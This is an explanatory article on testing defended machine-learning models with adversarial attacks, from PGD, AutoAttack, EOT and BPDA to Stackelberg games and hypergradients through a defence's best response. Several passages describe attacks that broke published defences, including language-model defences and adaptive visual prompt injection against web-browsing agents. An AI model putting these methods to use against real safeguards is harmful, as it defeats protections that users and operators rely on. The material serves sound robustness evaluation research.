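# Testing defended models with attacks that differentiate through a best response

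## Adaptive attacks, robust accuracy and games with a first mover

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A photograph of a cat with a faint pattern of noise added can look unchanged to a person while an image classifier labels it a truck. Researchers have proposed many defences, including training the model on altered examples, cleaning each input before the model processes it, letting the model adjust to the inputs it receives, and filtering its training data. A *defended model* is a model together with whatever its makers added to resist attack.

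To test a defended model, a tester searches for inputs that make it fail and reports how often the search succeeds. That success rate depends as much on the quality of the search as on the model, which is why better searches have later overturned so many published results. One family of searches treats the attacker and the defended model as two players who move in turn, and calculates how the second player's response would change if the first player's move changed slightly. This calculation takes a lot of computation and is easy to get wrong, so a tester needs to know when it is worth doing.

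### What the attacker may do

The rules of a test are usually called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sorts them into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Researchers mostly make the harshest assumption about knowledge, the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, and lacks at most a secret that the defender can easily replace, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

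The attacker's capabilities depend mostly on how far it may change an input, a limit called the perturbation budget and written ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. The attacker may change every value at once, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where δ is the change and the norm is the absolute size of δ's largest entry. The public leaderboard of robust models in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this budget for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

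An attack refutes a defence's robustness claim only if it stays within the threat model stated for that defence. If the claim covers perturbations up to 8/255, a success at 16/255 is worth knowing about but does not refute it. However, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* against artificially limiting the attacker's computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds per image instead of one but still succeeds on the same images, the defence has not added robustness.

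### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. In its exact form an input counts only if *every* permitted change leaves the answer right. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$ and a set of permitted changes $\Delta$,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{for all}\ \delta\in\Delta\big].$$

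Nobody can try every δ. Computing $R$ exactly is intractable in general and, as Croce and colleagues note, NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. A tester instead runs some attack $A$, which offers one change $\delta_i^A$ per input, and measures

$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^A)=y_i\big] \ \ge\ R.$$

The inequality holds because an input that survives every permitted change also survives the one that $A$ tried. If 500 of 1,000 images survive attack $A$, the true robust accuracy is at most 50%, and could be zero. If attack $B$ then breaks 60 of the survivors, the upper bound drops to 44%. Further attacks can lower the bound but never raise it, provided the tester counts an image as broken when any attack breaks it.

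So of two tests under the same threat model, the one that gives the lower accuracy is stronger. High accuracy can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Certification methods prove lower bounds on the true value, but these bounds are often far below it. In papers, *robust accuracy* often means $R_A$ for one specific attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, defines it as accuracy under a fixed-step version of the attack described next, and warns that such figures are very sensitive to the attack's settings.

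### The attacks that recur

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the basis of most gradient-based tests. The attacker chooses a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the input: the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. The attacker then takes a step that way, pushes the result back inside the budget, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

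$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, α for the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ for the permitted changes and Π for the clipping back into the budget. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.) With α at 2/255, a colour value that keeps moving the same way reaches the limit of 8/255 after four steps. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses lay close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better inputs.

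PGD relies on useful gradients, so it stalls under *gradient masking*, where damaging inputs exist but the gradients are useless or misleading. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using only the scores that the model gives to each class, without gradients. The attack starts with vertical stripes that use the full perturbation budget. It then repeatedly recolours a randomly placed square patch at the edge of the budget, keeping the change if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class. The patches shrink on a schedule. The attack can need up to several thousand queries per image.

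Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth is Square Attack. Each runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. One of the PGD versions uses a new loss because the gradient of the usual one, cross-entropy, can round to zero when all of a model's scores are multiplied by a large constant, even though the model's decisions stay the same. Across 43 models, their improved PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the new loss. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack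 as the standard tool of RobustBench.

Some defended models make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount, so their gradients differ from run to run. An attacker can handle this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which computes a gradient $g_j$ for each of $k$ random draws and follows the average. This average estimates the gradient of the model's expected output.

$$\bar g = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_k}{k}$$

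*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation (EOT) to make adversarial examples that keep working when the camera angle changes. Athalye and colleagues later used it against randomised defences. The designers of one such defence, which resized and padded images at random, had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy, while EOT reduced it to 0%.

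Other defences contain a step with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression. Athalye and colleagues devised Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack them. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged in the forward direction, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A cleaned image resembles the original, so the approximation can often be the identity function. The resulting gradient is only roughly correct, and the attack tends to need more steps. BPDA, combined with EOT where needed, still defeated a family of defences that crop, compress or reassemble images. It reduced the accuracy of the strongest one to zero, from over 60% in its designers' tests.

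### Fixed, adaptive and heuristic attacks

A *fixed attack* follows a procedure chosen without regard to the defence under test. Examples include AutoAttack with its standard settings and a stored list of prompts that once fooled another language model. An *adaptive attack* is one the tester designs or optimises with knowledge of the defence.

An attacker can adapt to a defence without using gradients. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares non-adaptive and adaptive attacks on software agents that browse websites for a user. The non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and always shows the agent the same default pop-up and landing page. The adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, read its responses and rewrite the page, all without computing derivatives.

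A *heuristic attack* uses a rule, a search, an approximate gradient or an example transferred from another model, rather than differentiating through the other side's response. It may be fixed or adaptive. For example, an attack is both heuristic and adaptive if the tester picks a BPDA stand-in to suit a particular cleaning step.

Researchers lost confidence in fixed attacks after repeated failures. The basic reason, according to Carlini and colleagues (2019), is that people tune existing attacks and their default settings against existing defences, so a new defence may well stop them by accident. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on broken gradients. They circumvented six of these completely and one partially. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models,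 it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack is itself a fixed attack, so these results also show that a good fixed attack can reveal overstated robustness, but Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test.

By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an attack described as adaptive, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. A common fault was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues mostly succeeded with simple tools, a better loss and ordinary gradient descent, and concluded that adapting an attack to a defence could not be automated.

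Later work has weakened that conclusion. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) tested whether language-model agents could attack the code of published image defences. One agent succeeded on 13% of them and the best on 21%. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that research agents had devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods. The case against fixed attacks also carried over to language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

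Croce and colleagues exclude from their leaderboard models whose gradients are zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack had proved reliable on them. The last group is relevant here because these models compute a new response to each input the attacker submits, so the attacker has to differentiate through that computation or find a way around it.

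### A game in which one side moves first

Economists model this order of play as a Stackelberg game, in which a *leader* commits to a choice and a *follower* observes it before choosing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that change the data they predict, gives the standard example of a firm that sets its output before its rivals do.

Suppose two bakeries sell bread at the same price. The price of a tray, in euros, is 12 minus the total number of trays they bake, and baking costs nothing. The first bakery, the leader, bakes $a$ trays. The second, the follower, sees $a$ and then bakes $b$ trays. The follower earns $b(12-a-b)$, which is largest at $b=(12-a)/2$. This rule, which gives the follower's optimal choice for each choice of the leader, is called the *best response* and written $b^*(a)$.

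Suppose both bakers start at 4 trays, so that the price is 4 and each takes in 16. If the first baker assumes that the neighbour will keep baking 4 trays, the first baker's takings are $a(8-a)$, which are already at their peak, so the gradient is zero. But for every extra tray the first baker bakes, the neighbour bakes half a tray less. With that reply included, the first baker's takings are $a(12-a)/2$, which are still rising at 4 trays and peak at 6, where the leader takes in 18 and the follower 9. The gradient that includes the effect of the reply is the *hypergradient*, and at 4 trays it is positive while the ordinary gradient is zero. The first baker could also find this improvement without calculus, by baking 5 trays one morning, seeing the neighbour cut back to 3.5 and counting takings of 17.50.

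The leader's task is a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another:

$$\max_a\ F\big(a, b^*(a)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad b^*(a)=\arg\max_b\ G(a,b).$$

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied this leader-follower structure to adversarial prediction, using spam as their running example. The email provider leads by committing to a filter. The spam sender studies the filter and rewrites the messages, balancing the chance of getting through against how much the text must be distorted. Such problems are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear. For games with many continuous variables, such as the weights of a neural network, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, proposed gradient ascent using the hypergradient, again with the defender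 as leader and the attacker as follower. The attacker leads instead when a defended model cleans an input or learns from it after the attacker has submitted it.

Someone testing such a model needs to know whether, under the same threat model, an attack that differentiates through the response exposes more failures than a competent attack that does not. A competent attack is adaptive, carefully tuned, and run until it stops making progress. Beating a fixed attack would prove little, since simple adaptive attacks routinely do that.

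The comparison is difficult because a new attack often changes several things together. Its designer may have understood the defence better, obtained a correct gradient where others had a wrong one, or used a particular method of computing that gradient, and a drop in measured accuracy does not show which of these caused it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, met this problem in defences that clean images with a generative model. Most designers of such defences considered BPDA, which uses an approximate gradient, the strongest available test. One group instead computed a gradient through the whole cleaning process, using a numerical method whose accuracy was in doubt.

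## Deciding who moves last

A test begins with a list of moves: what each side chooses, in what order, and what it has seen by then. The order determines which gradient the attack needs. Suppose a leader chooses $a$, a follower replies with $b^*(a)$, and the leader wants to raise $F(a,b^*(a))$. If both choices are single numbers, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{da}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}+\frac{db^*}{da}\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial b}.$$

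The direct term, $\partial F/\partial a$, is the effect of changing $a$ while the follower's choice stays fixed. The indirect term is the effect of the follower's response to that change. When the two bakeries bake 4 trays each, the direct term is zero. Each tray the neighbour bakes costs the leader 4 euros, and the neighbour bakes half a tray less for each tray the leader adds, so the indirect term is $(-\tfrac12)\times(-4)=2$ euros per tray.

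The follower's gradient has no indirect term, because no other player responds to the follower's move. An attacker who moves last therefore needs only an ordinary gradient. If the defence can still respond to the attack, the attacker needs the hypergradient or a substitute for it.

A system's description does not always make clear who moves last. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can study it and write messages that get through, so they follow, meaning they move last. If the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours while the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to consider how the *retrained* filter will treat their messages, so they lead. Drivers on ride-hailing platforms have also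 led. Groups of them logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to react to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had surged. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, repeated play settles at the outcome in which the slower side leads.

Moving last is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can be in other games, as it was for the second baker.

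### Four orders of play

In the simplest case, the defender trains a model, releases it and never changes it. The attacker inspects the weights $\theta$ and picks an altered input $x'$, which the model then classifies. Since $\theta$ does not depend on $x'$, the attacker can follow $\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y)$, as PGD does. The same holds if the model passes each input through a fixed cleaning formula, which the attacker can differentiate as one more layer, or if it draws random numbers independent of the input, which the attacker can average over.

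A defender who cannot reply is at a large disadvantage. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, considers a classifier that gets 2% of ordinary images wrong and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. The attacker submits unaltered test images until one is misclassified, which takes about 50 tries on average, and then submits that image repeatedly. This raises the error rate to 99.51%. Training against altered images does not help, because the attacker's images are unaltered. Goodfellow concludes that a model has to keep changing after deployment, which is an argument for letting the defender move last.

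A defence can move last by computing a fresh response to each input. After the defender trains the classifier and the attacker submits $x'$, the defence can solve an optimisation problem to produce a cleaned image $z^*(x')$ and pass that to the classifier. The classifier then never receives $x'$ itself, so the attacker can influence it only through the defence's response. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines nine defences that run an iterative computation for each prediction. Seven clean the input, and the other two adjust the model's internal activations. Some take a single gradient step and others as many as 40.

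How much of that influence counts as "indirect" depends partly on notation. If we write the cleaned image as $x'+r(x')$, where $r$ is the correction, $x'$ also has a direct effect. BPDA with the identity as its stand-in keeps this direct effect and ignores how the correction changes with $x'$. This approximation may be adequate when the correction hardly changes, but Croce and colleagues warn that it can be weaker when the cleaning takes many iterations.

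A defence may instead leave the inputs alone and retrain the model on them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, set out the moves as follows:

1. The defender may train a base model on labelled data.
2. The attacker receives a batch of clean test inputs with their labels, alters the inputs within the budget and hands them over without the labels.
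3. The defender learns an updated model from the altered inputs.
4. A referee measures the updated model's accuracy on those same altered inputs.

The attacker knows the updating procedure but not the random numbers the defender draws for it in step 3. The defender updates the model on the altered inputs, and the updated model must then make predictions on those same inputs.

Tests of such defences have gone wrong because the tester attacked an outdated version of the model. Runtime masking and cleansing, one of the defences that Chen and colleagues discuss, updates its model before each prediction. Its designers tested it partly with an attack that ran PGD on the model left over from the previous round. But the defence updated that model again, using the attacker's input, before classifying the input. A written list of moves would have exposed the mismatch. When a defence runs over many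 rounds, the list should also state whether the attacker can see the updated models from earlier rounds, whether it controls one image in a batch or all of them, and whether it may hold inputs back and choose their order. Chen and colleagues point out that all earlier work had fixed the order of the batches, which favours the defender.

The remaining case is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) studies an attacker who adds a small number of examples to a clean training set, for instance by putting them on websites that the learner will scrape. The learner trains on the mixture, and the attacker hopes the resulting model does badly on ordinary data. The poisoned examples play no part in the final test, so they can only do harm through the weights. Lu and colleagues note that simple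 gradient methods applied directly to this problem produce zero gradients. They also note that the order can be reversed, with a defender who knows about poisoning committing first, and that this changes the results significantly.

In the table, $p$ stands for the poisoned examples, and a star marks whatever the defence computes after the attacker has moved.

| Defence | Loss the attacker tries to raise | Direct term | Indirect term |
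|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | $L(\theta,\,x',\,y)$ | yes | none |
| Cleans each input | $L(\theta,\,z^*(x'),\,y)$ | none | yes |
| Adapts the model to test inputs | $L(\theta^*(x'),\,x',\,y)$ | yes | yes |
| Trains on altered data | $L(\theta^*(p),\,x,\,y)$ | none | yes |

When there is no direct term, a tester who forgets the indirect term will usually notice, because the gradient is zero and the attack does nothing. The mistake is easier to miss with a model that adapts to its test inputs. The direct term still gives a plausible gradient and the attack still breaks some inputs, so the tester may wrongly conclude that the model is robust on the rest.

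### When the indirect term vanishes

In some games the leader can leave out the indirect term without any error. Suppose the game is zero-sum, so that the follower chooses $b$ to make the leader's payoff $F$ as small as possible. At a minimum inside the permitted range, $F$ is flat in the direction of $b$, which means that $\partial F/\partial b=0$. The indirect term is a multiple of this quantity, so it disappears:

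$$\frac{dF}{da}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\bigg|_{b=b^*(a)}.$$

The reply still shifts when $a$ changes, but a small shift near the minimum barely changes the objective. The leader therefore doesn't need to differentiate the reply, but must still recompute it after every step.

Economists know this as the envelope theorem. Danskin's theorem extends it to followers who reach the limit of their budget, where $F$ need not be flat. The form that Mądry and colleagues use requires the follower's set of options to be compact and independent of the leader's choice, and the gradient with respect to the leader's choice to exist and be continuous. If the best response is also unique, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at that response.

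Adversarial training depends on this result. The defender first chooses weights to minimize the loss, and the attacker then chooses a perturbation to maximize the same loss. The defender can therefore find a damaging image with PGD and update the weights as if that image were ordinary training data, without differentiating through PGD.

The result assumes an exact best response, but real solvers stop early. Suppose the follower chooses $b$ to minimise $F(a,b)=(b-a)^2+b^2$. The best response is $b=a/2$, and at $a=10$ the true gradient is 10. If the follower's solver stops at 5.5 instead of 5, the direct term is 9. The indirect term, which is zero at the exact best response, is now 1, and adding it gives the correct 10.

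The correction is exact here only because the function is quadratic. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020) prove a more general version for smooth problems with a unique minimum in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*. If the gradient is estimated from the direct term alone, its error shrinks in proportion to the error of the inner solution. If the estimate also includes the indirect term, computed by implicit differentiation, its error shrinks with the square of the inner solution's error. Making the inner solution ten times more accurate therefore improves the direct-only estimate about tenfold and the full estimate about a hundredfold.

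Inexact inner solutions have mostly been a tolerable problem in adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly, but reports that the training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is more cautious, warning that the gradient can be misleading when the inner solution is far from optimal and noting that people generally stop the inner search early.

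Ties between worst-case perturbations cause a different problem. Mądry and colleagues had inferred from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the loss gradient at *any* worst-case perturbation reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found a counterexample. To see how one can arise, suppose a model has two weights and two perturbations do equal damage, with loss gradients $(1,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. A step of $(-1,-1)$, against the first gradient, lowers the first perturbation's loss by 2 but raises the second's by 1, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step of $(0,-1)$ would have lowered both. Latorre and colleagues propose a method that finds such steps, though they report that standard PGD training still does better on a common type of network, a result that current theory cannot explain.

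For someone attacking a defence, the most important condition is that both sides share one loss. This is almost never true when the attacker leads. A defence that reacts at test time does not know the correct label, so it cannot minimise the attacker's loss directly and instead minimises something else, such as the uncertainty of its own predictions. In data poisoning, the learner minimises the loss on the training set, including the poison, while the attacker wants to raise the loss on clean data. Ablin and colleagues show that when the objectives differ like this, the direct term does not estimate the true gradient, however accurately the follower solves its problem.

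An attacker could act as if the two sides' objectives agreed. Lu and colleagues describe this shortcut in earlier work on poisoning, where both sides share the loss on the poisoned training set. The attacker can then optimise without differentiating through training, but may produce examples that the model fails to fit while its accuracy on test data hardly drops.

### A defender who leads: the wine experiment

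The hypergradient is useful to whichever side leads, and that can be the defender. Naveiro and Ríos Insua tested this on data about 4,898 white wines, each with 11 measured indicators and a quality score. In their scenario a wine company predicts quality, on a scale from 0 to 10, with a linear regression. A competitor tampers with the measurements to drag the company's scores down. The company leads by choosing the weights $w$. The competitor sees them and replaces a wine's measurements $x$ with the $x'$ that minimises

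$$c\,(w\cdot x'-z)^2+\lVert x'-x\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the score the competitor wants, here 0 for every wine, and $c$ says how much the competitor cares about reaching it compared with the cost of tampering.

This attack has an exact solution. Setting the gradient with respect to $x'$ to zero gives $x'-x=-c\,(w\cdot x'-z)\,w$, so the competitor shifts the measurements along the weight vector. Multiplying both sides by $w$ and solving for the new prediction gives

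$$w\cdot x'=\frac{w\cdot x+c\lVert w\rVert^2 z}{1+c\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the honest prediction is 6, with $z=0$, $c=1$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2=0.5$. The attack lowers the prediction by 2, to $6/1.5=4$, using a shift of length $4\sqrt{0.5}\approx 2.8$. A shift of the same length in a random direction in 11 dimensions would typically move the prediction by only about 0.6 (root mean square), since most of it would be at right angles to $w$. Knowing the model therefore makes the attack $\sqrt{11}\approx 3.3$ times as effective, and the attacker needs no hypergradient for this.

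The company does need the hypergradient. Suppose there is a single measurement $x=6$ with a weight of 1, and again $c=1$ and $z=0$. The competitor changes the measurement to 3, so the prediction is 3. If the company treats the altered measurement as fixed, raising the weight to 1.1 seems to help, because the prediction would be 3.3. But the competitor would tamper more in response, and the prediction would be $6.6/2.21\approx 2.99$. The ordinary gradient of the prediction with respect to the weight is 3, but the hypergradient, which accounts for the competitor's response, is zero.

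Naveiro and Ríos Insua used two thirds of the wines to train two models. The first was an ordinary ridge regression, which penalises large weights but ignores any attacker. They trained the second by gradient descent with the hypergradient, assuming that the competitor would respond optimally. This took 131.6 seconds on average on a laptop processor, although the modelled competitor chose roughly 36,000 numbers. They then let the competitor see each model's weights and attack the remaining third of the wines.

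The game-trained model had the lower prediction error throughout. The two models coincided when $c$ was close to zero, since a competitor who does not care about the scores does not change the data. As $c$ grew, the ridge regression's error rose, while the game-trained model's error stayed almost constant.

This is evidence that a hypergradient can train a better defence, but it doesn't show how well hypergradients work as attacks, because in the evaluation the weights were already fixed and the competitor was a follower. The conditions also favoured the game-trained model, whose designers knew the competitor's target and the value of $c$ exactly.

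### What a best response assumes

Game theorists call that last condition, that the leader knows what the follower wants, common knowledge. In the wine example, a competitor with $c=0.2$ would lower the prediction from 6 only to about 5.5, and one with $c=5$ would lower it to 1.7, so a company that guesses $c$ wrong trains against the wrong attack. Adversarial risk analysis, a decision-theoretic approach that Ríos Insua helped to develop, drops the assumption. The defender treats the attacker's goals and costs as uncertain, works out a probability for each possible attack, and chooses the defence that does best on average. Naveiro and Ríos Insua name this as the eventual goal for their methods.

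A best response should also be unique, or the leader cannot predict it. When a follower has several equally good options, an *optimistic* leader assumes the follower will pick the one that is best for the leader, and a *pessimistic* leader assumes it will pick the one that is worst. Naveiro and Ríos Insua consider only problems with a single optimum. The wine attack qualifies because the squared penalty on tampering gives the competitor only one best choice.

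*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who places decoys on a computer network and an attacker who then chooses a target. Planning against a perfectly rational attacker tends to leave several targets equally attractive to the attacker, and the usual, optimistic convention is that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer. In one 16-node network, the defender's plan had a predicted score of −63.1 under this convention, but it scored about −80 against attackers who spread their choices over the tied targets.

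Rahman and colleagues replace the perfect attacker with a *quantal* one, who usually picks good targets but makes mistakes. If target $j$ is worth $U_j$ to the attacker, the probability of choosing it is

$$\sigma_j=\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}.$$

A quantal attacker chooses at random when $\lambda=0$ and approaches a best response as $\lambda$ grows. Plans made for a quantal attacker did better than plans made for a perfect one in all 144 combinations of network, scoring system, assumed $\lambda$ and true $\lambda$. They also did better against several attackers whose mistakes followed a different pattern. Against attackers who put most or all of their weight on the single best target, they did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points, on scores mostly in the seventies.

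These results are a good reason not to plan a real defence around a flawless opponent. They matter less for measuring robust accuracy, which already covers anything a confused attacker would try within the same budget. Random mistakes are also unlikely to expose rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker who searches for the failure may find it.

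"Strongest" has to mean most damaging to the model, which can differ from most rational. On an 8-node network, Rahman and colleagues found that a moderately confused attacker, with $\lambda$ near 0.5, hurt the defender most. The defender's best achievable score was −51.19 against this attacker and −48.94 against a perfectly rational one. This can happen because their attacker pursues its own gains, which are not simply the defender's losses. A tester avoids the problem by making the model's error the attacker's objective. The evaluation also depends on the test's purpose. Carlini and colleagues say that checking a spam detector against people who cannot access the model calls for a different evaluation from finding the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system.

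When the attacker leads, the follower is software, so a white-box tester can read its objective in the code. Its best response may not be unique, which is a bigger worry. A neural network can have many sets of weights that fit the same data about equally well, and which one the defence reaches depends on its starting point, its random numbers and its stopping rule. The tester should therefore finish by running the real defence afresh on the completed attack, with new random numbers if it uses any, and count only the failures that occur in that run. A defence that takes 40 steps towards a minimum classifies with whatever it has after step 40, so a gradient computed for the exact minimum may describe a response that the defence never gives.

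## Computing a gradient through a best response

To attack a defence that cleans each image by solving an optimisation problem, the attacker needs to know how the cleaned version would change if any one pixel of the submitted image changed slightly. With several variables on each side, the chain rule given earlier becomes

$$\nabla_a F\big(a,b^*(a)\big)=\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}+\left(\frac{db^*}{da}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial b}.$$

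The vector $\partial F/\partial b$ is easy to compute, but the matrix $db^*/da$ is hard because it has one entry for each pair of leader and follower variables. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, the matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million.

A tester also has to decide which version of the best response to differentiate. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026) survey physics simulators that return derivatives. They point out that such software may differentiate the finite computation that ran, the equation that this computation approximates, or the continuous dynamics behind the equation. The results can differ even when the code has no errors. Similarly, a tester can differentiate the steps that a solver actually takes, the exact optimum, or an idealised continuous path.

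Naveiro and Ríos Insua tried out their methods on a game simple enough to solve by hand. For one variable on each side, the payoffs of the leader and the follower are

$$F(a,b)=-(7a+b^2),\qquad G(a,b)=-3(b-a)^2.$$

Here the defender leads, but the formulas are the same if the attacker leads. The follower's best response is $b=a$, so the leader's payoff is $-7a-a^2$. Its derivative at $a=1$ is −9, which is the exact hypergradient. A leader who ignores the follower's response computes only the direct term, −7.

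The direct term is −7 everywhere. At $a=1$ it has the same sign as the full gradient and about three quarters of its size, but a leader who relies on it alone keeps lowering $a$ forever, even though the true payoff peaks at $a=-3.5$.

Now suppose that nobody knows the formula $b=a$, and that the follower's software finds its response by gradient ascent on $G$, starting from $b_0=0$ with step size $\eta=0.1$. Each step is

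$$b_{t+1}=b_t+0.1\cdot 6\,(a-b_t)=0.4\,b_t+0.6\,a.$$

At $a=1$ the solver passes through 0.6, 0.84 and 0.936, and gets closer to 1 with every step.

### Differentiating the optimality condition

*Implicit differentiation* ignores how the solver got to its answer. At an optimum inside the permitted range, the follower's gradient $\partial G/\partial b$ is zero. It has to remain zero as $a$ changes and $b^*$ moves along with it, so its total derivative with respect to $a$ is zero too:

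$$H\,\frac{db^*}{da}+M=0,\qquad H=\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial b^2},\quad M=\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial b\,\partial a}.$$

$H$, the Hessian, describes how the follower's gradient changes with the follower's own choice, and $M$ describes how it changes with the leader's. If $H$ is invertible, then $db^*/da=-H^{-1}M$, and the hypergradient is

$$\nabla_a F=\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}-M^{\top}H^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial b}.$$

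The order of multiplication determines the cost. Computing $H^{-1}M$ first means solving one linear system for each of the leader's variables, or 3,072 of them for the small image. Computing $H^{-1}\,\partial F/\partial b$ first takes a single system:

$$H v=\frac{\partial F}{\partial b},\qquad \nabla_a F=\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}-M^{\top}v.$$

The vector $v$ is called the adjoint. In the example, $H=-6$, $M=6$ and $\partial F/\partial b=-2$ at $b=1$, so $v=1/3$ and the hypergradient is $-7-6/3=-9$.

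Software can solve this system without storing $H$, because iterative solvers need only products of $H$ with a vector. Such a product measures how the gradient changes when $b$ moves in the direction of that vector. Automatic differentiation computes it in a small multiple of the time that $G$ takes. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, point out that finite differences also work and require two gradient computations and a subtraction. They used hypergradients to train language models as leaders against small perturbations of the word representations. Their German–English translation model scored 36.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 35.5 for the best rival method. Both scores are for unaltered text, so they don't show whether the model resists attacks.

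### Solving the linear system

One way to solve the system is with a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series $1+q+q^2+\dots=1/(1-q)$. One step of the follower's solver multiplies a small displacement of $b$ by $J=I+\eta H$, which is 0.4 in the example. If repeated multiplication by $J$ shrinks every displacement to zero, then

$$-H^{-1}=\eta\,(I+J+J^2+J^3+\dots).$$

With the exact response $b=1$, one term of the series gives a hypergradient of −8.2, two give −8.68 and three give −8.87. Each extra term requires one more Hessian-vector product. Keeping only one term replaces the inverse with a multiple of the identity matrix. *On Training Implicit Models* (2021) calls this shortcut the "one-step gradient". It takes little compute, but in the example it misses 40% of the indirect effect.

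The *conjugate gradient* method usually needs fewer products, because each new search direction preserves the progress made along earlier ones. The number it needs depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the follower's objective. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) compares the guaranteed convergence rates. At $\kappa=100$, the error bound shrinks by about 2% per step for the Neumann series and about 18% for conjugate gradients.

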